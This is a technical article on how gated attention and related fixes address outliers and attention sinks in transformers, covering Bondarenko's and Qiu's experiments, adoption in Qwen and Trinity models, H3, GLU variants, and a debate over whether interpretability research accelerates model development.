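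Masking all the coordinates during fine-tuning as well brought the average back up to 62.24%. The model had learned to work largely, but not completely, without its first token. In a separate run on school mathematics problems, accuracy was 14.59%, compared with 20.26% for ordinary fine-tuning. These results are evidence that removing the outliers can harm a model even when it has some training in which to adapt. However, a full mask removes everything the first token contributes to attention, so the experiment cannot show how much of the loss came from the outliers.

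## Gated attention: letting a head switch itself off

Most earlier remedies for outliers in low-precision arithmetic worked around them without addressing their cause. *Quantizable Transformers* (Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort, 2023) concludes that the outliers come from attention heads that have nothing to contribute, and proposes two changes to attention. One of these, a gate on each head's output, is now part of several large language models.

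### Outliers and heads that do nothing

Three researchers at Qualcomm AI Research ran a fine-tuned BERT model on a standard set of sentence pairs. In two late layers, they recorded every value in the feed-forward output that lay more than six standard deviations from the mean. These outliers occurred in only a few coordinates, and more than 97% of them were at full stops, commas and the marker that separates sentences.

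Bondarenko and colleagues then examined the attention head that works on the coordinate with the most outliers. It gave almost all its attention to the same punctuation marks and separators, whose value vectors were tiny, so it added almost nothing to the residual stream. In a small vision transformer, the outliers were at uninformative patches, such as background, and the next layer's head gave most of its attention to those patches. The researchers call this behaviour a no-op, a programming term for an instruction that does nothing.

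Their explanation starts with softmax, which can make a weight very small but never zero. To give a token one ten-thousandth of the sink's weight, a head needs the sink's logit to exceed the token's by 9.2, and for one millionth it needs a gap of 13.8. If doing nothing is best for the head, some unwanted weight always remains, so training keeps widening the gap. A wider gap requires larger entries in the head's input, but LayerNorm shrinks large entries before they reach the head. The previous layer's feed-forward block therefore has to produce extreme values to widen the gap.

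Under this explanation, outliers should grow throughout training. McClendon and colleagues later saw them peak and then decline, so it can explain only the growth.

### Clipping the weights or gating the output

Clipped softmax, the first of the two changes, lets a head reach a weight of exactly zero:

$$\text{clip}\big((\zeta-\gamma)\,\text{softmax}(a)+\gamma,\;0,\;1\big)$$

The formula stretches the weights to a range slightly wider than 0 to 1, then clips them to between 0 and 1. With $\zeta = 1$ and $\gamma = -0.03$, a weight of 0.5 becomes 0.485 and any weight below 0.029 becomes zero. A head that spreads its attention evenly over 128 tokens gives each a weight of 0.0078, so after clipping the head outputs zero.

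With $\gamma = -0.003$, a head can't switch itself off completely on a 128-token text, because the cutoff is 0.003 and 128 weights that add up to 1 can't all lie below it. Experiments on BERT with texts of up to 128 tokens are consistent with this. The largest value in the attention output averaged 735 with ordinary softmax, 688 with $\gamma = -0.003$ and 20 with $\gamma = -0.03$. The right $\gamma$ depends on the length $T$ of the text. In a smaller BERT, $\gamma = -\alpha/T$ with $\alpha$ between 2 and 4 worked well for lengths from 32 to 256 tokens.

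The other change multiplies each head's output by a number between 0 and 1, which a small linear function computes from the current token's vector. If the number is close to zero, the head adds almost nothing, whatever its attention weights are. In BERT, the gates add 780 parameters per layer, less than 0.009% of the model in total.

Bondarenko and colleagues trained three kinds of model from scratch, including OPT, Meta's family of language models, and then converted all weights and activations to 8 bits.

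| Model and measure | Ordinary attention | Clipped softmax | Gated attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, perplexity | 4.49 | 4.39 | 4.45 |
| BERT in 8 bits, perplexity | 1,294 | 4.52 | 4.65 |
| OPT-125M, perplexity | 15.84 | 16.29 | 15.55 |
| OPT-125M in 8 bits, perplexity | 21.18 | 37.20 | 16.02 |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet accuracy (%) | 80.75 | 80.89 | 81.01 |
| Vision transformer in 8 bits, accuracy (%) | 69.24 | 79.77 | 79.82 |

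Both changes restored the performance of the 8-bit versions of BERT and the vision transformer. On OPT, clipped softmax made performance worse, and the researchers had no explanation. One possible reason is that each token in OPT can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, while each token in BERT can attend to the whole text. The tenth token in OPT can therefore attend to only ten tokens. Even if the head spreads its attention evenly, each gets a weight of 0.1, far above a cutoff suited to a text of 512 tokens, so the head cannot switch itself off there.

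If the gates started training almost fully open, the models behaved like ordinary ones and developed outliers. If the gates started almost closed, the outliers were small but the models were much worse. A wide range of starting values avoided both problems, about 0.25 to 0.9 in BERT and 0.1 to 0.5 in the vision transformer.

The gates also helped less in larger models. In an OPT model with 1.3 billion parameters, the gate reduced the 8-bit perplexity from 990 to 30, but the same model scored 12.2 at full precision. The largest value in its attention output was still 67, compared with 8.7 in the gated 125-million-parameter model. Bondarenko and colleagues expected the same effect in very large models but lacked the resources to test it.

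### A gain that needed only one expert

The LSTM, a 1997 neural network for sequences, used gates to control which information passes from one step to the next. By 2025 several new attention designs also contained gates, but combined them with other changes, so the gates' own contribution was unclear.

Qiu and colleagues, most of them on Alibaba's Qwen team, ran into this problem with Switch Heads, a design that provides several versions, or experts, of matrices such as the value matrix. Each token selects a few experts using sigmoid scores. The team tested the design in a mixture-of-experts language model, whose feed-forward blocks also consist of many experts. The model has 15 billion parameters but uses about 2.5 billion for each token. Perplexity was 6.026 with ordinary attention and 5.870 with eight value experts, of which each token used two. The best result was 5.808, with a single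 value expert.

With a single expert, there is nothing to select, and the design reduces to a sigmoid score that multiplies the value vectors. The gain must therefore have come from this gate. The researchers then trained more than 30 variants of gated attention to find out where a gate helps and why.

### Five places for a gate

All the variants with a multiplying gate share one formula:

$$Y' = Y \odot \sigma(XW_\theta), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

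Here $Y$ is the quantity to control, $X$ holds the token vectors after normalization, $W_\theta$ is a learned matrix and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The gate can act on the queries, keys or values, or on the attention output before or after the output matrix. It can have one number for each entry or one for the whole head.

The head from the first section has no relevant token to attend to, so it outputs the average of three irrelevant values. If two entries of this average are 3 and −1 and the gate's input for the current token is −4, the gate is 0.018 and the entries become 0.054 and −0.018. If the gate's input is 3, the gate is 0.953 and the entries hardly change.

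Qiu and colleagues trained each 15-billion-parameter variant on 400 billion tokens. As controls, they gave ungated models extra parameters elsewhere. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, scored as a percentage.

| Variant | Added parameters (millions) | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | 6.026 | 58.79 |
| More key and value heads | 50 | 5.979 | 59.78 |
| More query heads | 201 | 5.953 | 58.45 |
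| More experts | 400 | 5.964 | 58.84 |
| Gate on the queries | 201 | 5.981 | 58.74 |
| Gate on the keys | 25 | 6.016 | 59.18 |
| Gate on the values | 25 | 5.820 | 59.17 |
| Gate on the head's output | 201 | 5.761 | 60.82 |
| Gate on the head's output, one number per head | 1.6 | 5.792 | 60.05 |
| Gate after the output matrix | 100 | 6.017 | 59.41 |

The gate on the head's output was best on both measures. The model with more query heads added as many parameters and the one with more experts added twice as many, but neither came close in perplexity. A gate with one number per head achieved nearly nine-tenths of the perplexity gain while adding about 0.01% to the model's size. Gating slowed the model by less than 2%.

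The 2-point gain on MMLU is less clear. The ungated models range from 58.45 to 59.78, so much of the gain could be variation between training runs, and the table doesn't show the spread over repeated runs.

The gate acts after softmax has mixed the values. Raschka points out in *gated attention*, an online explainer, that it therefore does not change the attention weights, the size of the cache or the computation needed for long texts. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves that the altered softmax denominator in gpt-oss also acts as a gate. The attention logits alone determine how far that gate opens, whereas Qiu and colleagues' gate has its own weights.

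### Non-linearity

Qiu and colleagues offer two explanations for the gain. One is that a gate makes attention more expressive. A head multiplies each token's vector by the value matrix $W_V$, averages the results, and multiplies the average by its part of the output matrix $W_O$. The two matrices are equivalent to a single matrix, $W_V W_O$, which can write to the residual stream in at most 128 independent directions because the values in these heads have only 128 entries. Any non-linear step between the two matrices prevents them from merging and lets the head compute a wider range of functions.

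This would explain why a gate after the output matrix barely helped, since it doesn't separate the two matrices. Other non-linear steps between them also lowered perplexity. Applying RMSNorm to each head's output brought it down to 5.847 with almost no extra parameters, and the smooth function SiLU brought it down to 5.975.

One of their experiments counts against the explanation. They replaced the gate with a linear function of the token's vector and added the result to the head's output instead of multiplying. This has no non-linear step, yet perplexity fell to 5.882, a larger improvement than SiLU gave. The linear function adds 201 million parameters, but adding the same number through extra query heads lowered perplexity only to 5.953.

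### Gates that close for some tokens

Their other explanation is that the gate can close, and can do so for some tokens and not others. In the best model, gate values averaged 0.116, and many were close to zero. Qiu and colleagues tested each property by removing it and keeping the other.

1. A fixed gate has one learned number per entry, the same for every token. Perplexity was 5.917.
2. A half-open gate depends on the token but uses $0.5 + 0.5\,\sigma(x)$, so it never falls below 0.5. Perplexity was 5.900.

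The full gate improved on the baseline by 0.265, compared with 0.109 for the fixed gate and 0.126 for the half-open gate. More than half of the gain is therefore lost if the gate can't vary with the token, and about the same amount if it can't close.

Qiu and colleagues attribute the fixed gate's remaining gain to non-linearity, but multiplying each entry by a constant is a linear operation, and the output matrix could absorb the constants. The fixed gate must help in some other way, perhaps by changing how training proceeds, since its values start at 0.5 and so initially halve every head's output. The experiments show that a gate should be able to close for particular tokens, but not how much non-linearity contributes.

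### What changed inside the model

Qiu and colleagues also measured first-token attention, averaged over all heads and layers, and the largest value in each layer's output, averaged over layers.

| Variant | Average gate value | Attention to the first token | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | – | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.026 |
| Gate on the head's output | 0.116 | 4.8% | 94 | 5.761 |
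| The same, one number per head | 0.172 | 7.3% | 98 | 5.792 |
| The same, one gate shared by all heads | 0.271 | 30.1% | 286 | 5.801 |
| Gate on the values | 0.221 | 29.7% | 125 | 5.820 |
| Fixed gate | 0.335 | 36.4% | 471 | 5.917 |
| Half-open gate | 0.653 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.900 |

In layer 21, the first token got 83% of the attention in the baseline and 4% in the gated model. The gate doesn't act on the attention weights, so this change must have arisen in training. A head that can switch itself off with a gate no longer needs to learn to attend to a token with an empty value vector.

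The sizes of the heads' outputs fit this explanation. The average size of an output entry was 0.71 before the gate and 0.05 after it, close to the average in the ungated model. The gated model gets small outputs by closing gates, while the ungated model presumably gets them by attending to the first token.

A gate on the values removed most of the massive activations but left much of the sink, which Qiu and colleagues took as evidence that sinks do not need massive activations. The sink probably remained because this gate depends on the token the head reads from, not the token it is updating. Suppose a head should copy a name when it updates a pronoun and do nothing when it updates a comma. The gate on the name's value is the same in both cases, so the head still has to send the comma's attention elsewhere. A single gate for all heads has a similar weakness, since different heads need to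 be off at different tokens.

The table also weakens the link between attention sinks and quality. The model with one shared gate gave the first token about four times as much attention as the model with one number per head, yet their perplexities were nearly the same, at 5.801 and 5.792. Most of the improvement in perplexity evidently doesn't require removing the sink.

### Higher learning rates

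Large learning rates and large batches can make training faster and better, but they also cause sudden spikes in the loss. To test whether gates help, Qiu and colleagues trained ordinary language models of 1.7 billion parameters with and without gates. They narrowed the feed-forward blocks in the gated versions to keep the parameter counts equal.

| Layers and training text | Highest learning rate | Perplexity, baseline | Perplexity, gated |
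|---|---|---|---|
| 28 layers, 400 billion tokens | 0.004 | 7.499 | 7.404 |
| 28 layers, 3.5 trillion tokens | 0.0045 | 6.180 | 6.130 |
| 48 layers, 400 billion tokens | 0.004 | 7.421 | 7.288 |
| 48 layers, 400 billion tokens | 0.008 | 9.195 | 7.325 |
| 48 layers, 1 trillion tokens | 0.0053 | 7.363 | 7.101 |
| 48 layers, 1 trillion tokens | 0.008 | Diverged | 7.078 |

At the highest learning rate, the baseline either became much worse or diverged, while the gated model trained normally. Sandwich norm also stabilized the baseline in the 400-billion-token run, but the baseline's perplexity of 7.407 was then barely better than the ordinary model's at half the learning rate. When the learning rate doubled, the gated model's MMLU score rose from 52.44 to 54.47, though its perplexity got slightly worse.

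At ordinary learning rates, which Qiu and colleagues mostly tuned for the baseline, gating helped only a little. In the longest run, it lowered perplexity by 0.05 and raised the MMLU score by half a point. Developers with a stable training recipe can expect about that much improvement, and more only if the gate lets them train more aggressively.

"Gated Attention for Large Language Models: Non-linearity, Sparsity, and Attention-Sink-Free" suggests that gated models are more stable because their smaller activations cause fewer rounding errors in BF16. In that format, neighbouring numbers are 8 apart between 1,024 and 2,048, so adding 3 to 1,056 leaves it at 1,056. Between 64 and 128, they are only 0.5 apart.

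Qiu and colleagues tested whether large activations in the residual stream cause the instability by clipping the output of every attention and feed-forward block, first to a limit of 300 and then to 100, before adding it to the stream. The baseline still failed at a learning rate of 0.008, which suggests that large activations are not the only cause. However, clipping has side effects, such as cutting off the gradient for any value beyond the limit. Qiu and colleagues left the cause for further work.

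### Texts longer than those in training

They had trained the models on texts of 4,096 tokens. To extend the models' context to about 32,000 tokens, they adjusted the rotary position embeddings and trained on 80 billion more tokens. They then used YaRN, which rescales the position embeddings of a finished model, to reach 128,000 tokens without further training. The RULER benchmark tests whether a model can find and combine information in long texts.

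| Text length (tokens) | Baseline | Gated | Baseline after YaRN | Gated after YaRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 88.89 | 90.56 | 82.90 | 88.13 |
| 16,000 | 83.15 | 84.61 | 61.23 | 76.74 |
| 32,000 | 79.50 | 79.77 | 37.94 | 72.88 |
| 64,000 | – | – | 37.51 | 66.60 |
| 128,000 | – | – | 31.65 | 58.82 |

Before YaRN, the two models scored almost the same at 32,000 tokens, so attention sinks do no visible harm at lengths the model has trained on. After YaRN, the gated model scored 58.8 at 128,000 tokens and the baseline scored 31.7. Much of this gap comes from YaRN harming the baseline even at lengths it could already handle. At 32,000 tokens, the baseline's score fell by more than half, while the gated model's fell by 7 points.

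Qiu and colleagues proposed that the baseline uses sinks to adjust its attention distribution, and that this adjustment stops working when YaRN changes the position embeddings. A gated model controls its heads through the tokens' vectors, so the change affects it less. They say they have no rigorous theory of how sinks affect models on longer texts. They also tested only one way of extending the models to longer texts without training, so the result may be due as much to YaRN as to sinks.

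*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) objects that the evidence extends only to contexts of 128,000 tokens and covers only models in which every token can attend to the whole preceding text. Developers now aim for contexts of a million tokens and often use forms of attention that need less computation.

### Other groups' results

The gate's effect on sinks has replicated better than its effect on quality. In the 7-billion-parameter models of Shangwen Sun and colleagues, a token-dependent gate removed nearly all sinks and spikes but did not improve perplexity. That run was a quarter as long as Qiu and colleagues' main comparison and used an ordinary learning rate, so it provides little evidence for or against the benefits Qiu and colleagues found at higher learning rates.

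*What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) compares gated attention with other ways of changing sinks during training. The gate's extra linear layer used more memory in training, and the paper's own methods reached a comparable loss without that layer. One intervention, force-sink masking, strengthened the sink at the first token, while the residual stream's vectors stayed much shorter than in an ordinary model. The DynamicTanh model shows a similar pattern.

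Qiu and colleagues' paper won one of the four best-paper awards at NeurIPS 2025, one of the main machine-learning conferences. The selection committee expected developers to adopt the gate widely because it is easy to implement and the evidence for it is extensive. The committee also remarked that only a group with industrial computing resources could have done the work, which helps explain why so few independent replications exist at the same scale.

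### Models that use the gate

Alibaba had already released a model with the gate by the time of the award. Qiu and colleagues state in the final version of their paper that the Qwen3-Next models use it. vLLM (2025), a program for running language models, supported these models from 11 September 2025. According to LMSYS's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026), the main Qwen models from 3.5 through 3.8 kept the same design.

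In these models, one layer in four uses gated softmax attention. The other three use Gated DeltaNet, which compresses the earlier text into a fixed-size memory and also has gates. Trinity Large, from the American company Arcee AI, uses gated attention in every layer.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Layers with gated attention | Layers with Gated DeltaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 80 | 12 | 36 |
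| Qwen3.5, largest version | 397 | 15 | 45 |
| Trinity Large | 400 | 60 | 0 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 125 | 12 | 36 |

In *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026) give several reasons for adopting the gate, including weaker attention sinks and better results on long texts. Avoiding loss spikes mattered particularly to them because they had limited time and computing power. Their three models trained on 10 to 17 trillion tokens without any loss spikes.

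Trinity's stability can't be attributed to the gate alone, because the model also has QK normalization, sandwich norm and several other stabilizing features, and the team does not report a version without the gate. Early runs of the largest model were still unstable in the part that assigns tokens to experts, and the team had to change how that part balances its load. Sirovatka and colleagues also found that the model could handle texts longer than those in its training, which they attribute to the gate combined with a pattern of windowed and full attention layers.

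Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which Alibaba released in August 2026 as a preview of its next generation, replaces full attention with a sparse version that selects about 2,000 earlier tokens for each new one. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) reports a RULER score of 93.0 on texts of 512,000 to a million tokens, compared with 90.1 for the same model with full attention. On a harder retrieval test, both versions did badly at a million tokens, scoring 26.4 and 20.7. Both versions have the gate, so these results don't measure its contribution at these lengths.

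### Gates on the residual stream

Gated attention does not remove every outlier. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026), a follow-up from the Qwen team, found that models with gated attention still had some unusually large values in the residual stream. The proposed reason is that the model uses these values, which make RMSNorm shrink all the other entries, to control the size of those entries. If so, a gate that rescales the entries directly should make the outliers unnecessary. The team's version, GatedNorm, places one after the normalization:

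$$\text{GatedNorm}(u) = \text{RMSNorm}(u)\odot\sigma\big(W_2\,\text{SiLU}(W_1\,\text{RMSNorm}(u))\big)$$

The matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$ are narrow, which keeps the overhead low. GatedNorm reduced the outliers and the loss in models that already had gated attention, though in one 28-layer comparison in "On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture" the loss fell only from 1.789 to 1.787. A version with a single gate value for the whole vector removed the outliers about as well but performed hardly better than the baseline.

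Qwen3.8-Flash-Next widens its residual stream to four parallel branches and builds this gate into it. Each block reads a gated average of the branches and writes its output back to all four. The Qwen team tested stability by training at four times the best learning rate. The new design remained stable, while the previous one had frequent loss spikes despite already using gated attention. The residual-stream gate accounted for much of the difference in a comparison that changed nothing else. So although gated attention widened the range of safe learning rates in Qiu and colleagues' experiments, it did not make training stable at every rate.

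The Qwen team also found that gating lets a model store its residual stream in an 8-bit floating-point format, because the gates limit what each block writes and so keep the values within a narrow range. This halves the memory traffic for the residual stream compared with BF16, with almost no loss of quality.

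## Whether looking inside produced the fixes or explained them afterwards

Researchers arrived at gated attention by two different routes. In 2023, Bondarenko and colleagues inferred the need for a gate from outliers inside BERT, and in 2025 Qiu and colleagues came across its benefit while testing a different design. A fix that works is therefore poor evidence that anyone understood the fault. Three questions test this better:

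1. Order: did someone see the oddity inside a model before proposing the fix? A later observation can explain a fix but can't have produced it.
2. Prediction: did the explanation predict something new that an experiment then confirmed? Several explanations usually fit the data that prompted them.
3. Survival: did the explanation hold up when researchers tested it further? A fix can stay in use after its explanation has failed.

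| Fix | Earlier version | Order | Prediction | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QK normalization | Normalized queries and keys for translation, 2020 | Yes. Engineers saw logits above 50,000 first | Yes, but after the fix. A larger model diverged as forecast | Mostly. Slowing the growth of the suspected weights also helped, but entropy collapse looks like a result, not the cause |
| Registers | Memory tokens for translation, 2020 | Yes. Researchers saw the high-norm patches first | Yes. The extra tokens took over the high norms | Partly. The fix lasted, but constants can replace the stored information on ImageNet |
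| Sink remedies | Memory tokens at the start of a text, 2020 | Yes for keeping the first tokens, no for adding 1 to the softmax denominator | Yes. Sinks vanished when weights no longer had to sum to 1 | Partly. Researchers still dispute what sinks are for, and some outlets leave the first token as a sink |
| Gated attention | Gates in the LSTM, 1997 | Yes in 2023, no in 2025 | Yes. Gates that cannot vary by token left most of the sink | Partly. The effect on sinks replicated, the effect on perplexity did not |

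Earlier versions of these designs are evidence against crediting inspection with inventing them. Henry and colleagues normalized queries and keys three years before the vision transformer with oversized logits, and Burtsev and colleagues put memory tokens in front of their texts three years before registers. But both groups had other purposes. Henry and colleagues wanted better translation from little data, and their models were not diverging. Looking inside a failing model gave later engineers a reason to choose one old technique over the many others.

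### The case for debugging

A programmer may fix a crash by printing the program's variables, finding one that is far too large and limiting it, but never learn why it grew.

Much of the work on transformers followed this pattern, starting with failures that were visible without looking inside the model. A large vision transformer diverged during training, an object-discovery program did badly on DINOv2, and BERT stopped working when quantized to 8 bits. In each case, researchers looked for unusual internal values because they already knew something was wrong.

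Xiao's account of attention sinks for MIT HAN Lab describes the same order of events. As an intern at Meta in 2023, he had to make a language model handle conversations longer than those it was trained on. He plotted the attention maps only after the model had failed when its oldest tokens were dropped. His fix does not remove the model's dependence on its first tokens. Intel added the method to its software by October 2023, and Hugging Face did so in December. Xiao already suspected that softmax was the cause, but Gu and colleagues published their experiments on the softmax constraint only in 2024.

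Researchers still disagree about whether attention sinks exist to switch heads off or to stop tokens' vectors from blending together. Qiu and colleagues could not explain why gated models tolerate higher learning rates.

Engineers have changed the attention calculation several times, through QK normalization, the sink remedies and gates, without a general answer to why models attend where they do. *Progress on Attention*, an informal update by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues on Anthropic's interpretability team, calls this question the core remaining problem. The team trained a substitute for single layers of an 18-layer transformer, which breaks the layer's work into 100,000 features that each move one kind of information between tokens. Many of the features were easy to interpret, but the method copies its attention patterns from the original model, so it can't show how they arise.

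### The case for insight

By editing a few neurons, Jiang and colleagues could both remove the fault and make it appear wherever they wanted, which would be hard to do by luck. But their work does not explain why training produces such neurons, and it came two years after registers were introduced.

The predictions about gates are also good evidence. If heads use sinks to switch themselves off for particular tokens, a gate that is the same for every token, or that never closes, should leave the sink in place. Qiu and colleagues' fixed and half-open gates left most of the sink in place, and Shangwen Sun and colleagues got a similar result with a fixed gate in a different model.

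These implications are easier to draw after the experiments than before. Wortsman and colleagues did something harder by correctly predicting, before training a larger model, that it would diverge.

In two cases, Bondarenko and colleagues' gate and Darcet and colleagues' registers, an explanation led directly to the fix. Darcet and colleagues added registers because they thought the model was using background patches for storage. Later experiments with constant vectors cast doubt on that explanation, but its main practical implication, that adding a token would help, was correct.

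### H3, a design drawn from a discovered circuit

QK normalization, registers, sink remedies and gates all began with a problem inside a model. *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2022) started from a strength of transformers, their induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic had argued that this ability accounts for most of what transformers learn from examples in their prompts.

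Fu and colleagues wanted to improve state space models, which read a text in order and carry a state from one token to the next. For long texts, these models need far less computation than attention, but in 2022 they were clearly worse at predicting language. The basic layer updates its state $x$ with each new input $u$ as follows:

$$x_i = A x_{i-1} + B u_i, \qquad y_i = C x_i + D u_i$$

These equations never multiply one token by another, so the layer can't compare tokens directly. The researchers tested small models on two artificial tasks. In the induction task, the model sees a special marker, then other tokens, then the marker again, and must output the token that followed the marker the first time. In associative recall, it sees a list of pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1" followed by "a", and must answer "2".

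Two existing state space layers did badly on these tasks, and the researchers concluded that the layers could not remember what followed a particular event or compare tokens across a text. They built a layer called H3 to supply both abilities:

$$Q \odot \text{SSM}_{\text{diag}}\big(\text{SSM}_{\text{shift}}(K) \odot V\big)$$

As in attention, $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are learned projections of the input. To recall that "a" goes with "2", the layer works as follows:

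1. The shift layer delays its input by one token. When the model reads "2", this layer's output shows that the previous token was "a".
2. The first multiplication uses this output to let "2" through. After any other key, it blocks the value.
3. The diagonal layer stores "2" and keeps it available for the rest of the text.
4. The second multiplication releases "2" when the current token is "a" again.

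Fu and colleagues then trained 12-layer models of about 125 million parameters on 50 billion tokens of web text to see whether the skill carried over to real language. Task scores are percentages.

| Layer | Induction task | Associative recall | Perplexity on web text | Perplexity with two attention layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0 | 25.0 | – | – |
| S4D | 35.6 | 86.0 | 24.9 | – |
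| Gated State Spaces | 6.8 | 78.0 | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| Attention | 100.0 | 100.0 | 20.6 | – |

H3 came within 0.4 points of the transformer, while the better of the older layers was 3.4 points behind. This confirmed the prediction that better recall would mean better language modelling. H3 is the clearest case here of researchers using a discovery inside a model to set the target for a new design.

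The last column complicates this. Gated State Spaces scored barely above chance on the induction task, but replacing two of its twelve layers with attention brought it within 0.2 points of the H3 hybrid. The attention layers presumably provided the recall it lacked. If so, the diagnosis was right, but the specially designed layer mattered much less once the model had a little attention. The artificial tasks also ranked the two older layers in the wrong order, with S4D doing better on both tasks but worse on real text.

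The team later trained hybrid models of up to 2.7 billion parameters, which had lower perplexity than transformers of the same size. They credit much of that scaling to FlashConv, a faster algorithm that was not based on induction heads. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next models also combine a minority of attention layers with layers that need less computation and keep a fixed-size memory, but this similarity does not show that H3 influenced them.

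### GLU variants, a change adopted without an explanation

Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, changed the feed-forward block without examining any activations. The standard block applies ReLU to one expanded version of the token's vector $x$. A gated linear unit, or GLU, the family to which SwiGLU belongs, multiplies two expanded versions after passing one of them through a function $f$:

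$$\text{FFN}(x) = \big(f(xW) \odot xV\big)W_2$$

In the original GLU, published a few years earlier for convolutional networks, $f$ is the sigmoid function. Shazeer tried several other functions. This block has three matrices instead of two, so he narrowed it from 3,072 to 2,048 entries to keep the number of parameters the same in every model. He trained each model to fill in missing pieces of text. A larger study, *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), tested several of the variants alongside many other published changes.

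| Feed-forward block | Loss, 2020 | Loss, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.677 | 1.865 |
| GELU, no gate | 1.679 | 1.863 |
| Swish, no gate | 1.683 | 1.865 |
| GLU (sigmoid) | 1.663 | 1.834 |
| ReGLU | 1.645 | 1.832 |
| GEGLU | 1.633 | 1.807 |
| SwiGLU | 1.636 | – |
| Bilinear (no function $f$) | 1.648 | – |

The differences are larger than chance would explain. In shorter runs, repeated four times for each design, GEGLU beat the standard block by 0.055, and the spread between runs was at most 0.010. The 2021 retest found an advantage of about the same size, while several other modifications, such as the Evolved Transformer, did worse than the standard model.

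Replacing ReLU with GELU or Swish did not help, but using the same functions with a gate did. Even the bilinear version, which has no function $f$, achieved about two-thirds of GEGLU's gain, so most of that gain seems to come from multiplying the two vectors. Shazeer wrote, "We offer no explanation as to why these architectures seem to work."

SwiGLU was widely adopted without a good explanation of why it works. *Dependency-Aware Semi-Structured Sparsity of GLU Variants in Large Language Models* (2024) calls it the most widely used GLU variant in recent language models, while *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) still describes the theoretical reasons for its success as poorly understood. Researchers looked inside SwiGLU blocks because of a side effect, the massive activations that these blocks amplify in Llama and Qwen models.

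GEGLU lowered the loss by 0.044, which reduces perplexity by about 4%. Gated attention reduced perplexity by about the same proportion in Qiu and colleagues' main comparison. The models and tasks differ, so the match is a coincidence. Still, nobody could explain GEGLU's gain, while gated attention's similar gain has several detailed explanations.

Inspection seems to have helped models avoid particular failures much more than it improved their general quality. These failures included the vision transformer's divergence and the language models' breakdown after losing their first tokens. Registers likewise helped DINOv2 much more with object discovery, where it had done badly, than with segmentation.

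### Whether interpretability speeds up AI development

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside trained networks. Researchers disagree about whether it has made models better, partly because they define the term differently.

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) considers it unfair to claim that the field has not led to improvements. His examples include register tokens, H3, and an image classifier that Zeiler and Fergus improved in 2013 with a new method for seeing what a network responds to. He also mentions the long study of outlier values and attention sinks. He admits that much of this analysis was informal and intuitive, but still counts it as interpretability. QK normalization also qualifies by that standard, since it followed from a plot of attention logits.

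*Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, a forum post, uses a narrower standard. Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out the actual computations a network carries out. The post describes three ways in which it could speed up the development of more capable models:

1. It could produce an improvement directly, if a change that makes a network easier to read also makes it better.
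2. It could inspire new designs.
3. It could give engineers better tools, so that they need fewer rounds of trial and error.

According to the post, attempts at the first had not yet produced a more capable network. The second had happened twice, in papers whose authors confirmed that induction heads were a core motivation. The post attributes most past progress to "a mix of high-level insights and trial and error". That also describes registers and gated attention fairly well, since in both cases researchers began with a rough idea of what the model lacked and settled the details through many training runs.

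In the same post, interpretability researcher Neel Nanda thought the field had done little for either capabilities or safety, mostly because it was not yet good at interpreting networks. He expected it to help both if it succeeded. Stephen Casper doubted that much of this work was relevant to engineers, and added that making a network easier to interpret usually makes it perform worse.

*Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Draye, Lei and colleagues, 2026) measured this trade-off. The researchers added an on-off switch to each connection between two tokens in a trained model, then trained it to turn off as many switches as possible while keeping the loss under a set limit. In a 7-billion-parameter model, only 0.44% of the connections stayed on, and the circuits for particular tasks needed up to 100 times fewer connections, which made the model much easier to study.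 It also became slightly worse at predicting text, as the loss rose from 2.24 to 2.287, just under the limit of 2.29. A stricter limit might have made this increase smaller, but the method was not meant to improve the model.

Others have worried that interpretability would speed up AI development too much. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* presents H3 as a real example of a risk that had seemed theoretical. It says H3 will probably not become the leading architecture, but argues that the case strengthens the reasons for keeping some interpretability research private. One reply objects that researchers had often credited interpretability for improvements, but that none of those improvements had contributed to a state-of-the-art model or lasted as models grew. It cites the Bitter Lesson, Rich Sutton's argument that general methods that use more computation eventually beat designs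 built on human knowledge.

The later history of the fixes counts against the reply, at least on Potts's broad definition. All three have lasted as models grew. QK normalization is in OLMo 3, registers are in a vision transformer with 6.7 billion parameters, and gated attention is in a language model with 400 billion. The fixes also fit the Bitter Lesson better than the reply implies, because none encodes human knowledge about language or images. Potts makes this point about position encodings, which researchers improved after studying the limits of the old ones. On the narrow definition, the reply is harder to dismiss, since these fixes came from measuring vector lengths, logits and attention weights, not from reconstructing a circuit.

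### Using interpretability during training

Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* proposes using such measurements to control what a model learns. It compares current methods to guesswork, because developers train a model, test it, adjust the setup and train again. Goodfire wants to split each training update into parts that people can name, so that developers can keep some and reject others. If a model learns arithmetic from text written in pirate slang, for example, they could keep the arithmetic and discard the slang. Goodfire says its current techniques can shape only relatively simple behaviours. The company was founded to apply interpretability, so it has a commercial interest in the plan.

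One principle is to avoid fighting training. If developers delete the unwanted direction from each update, the model learns the same thing another way. Research on massive activations and attention sinks supports this. A spike grew back after McClendon and colleagues removed it, and models still formed sinks when Shangwen Sun and colleagues suppressed the spikes. Registers, learned keys and gates worked by giving the model another way to do what it was already doing.

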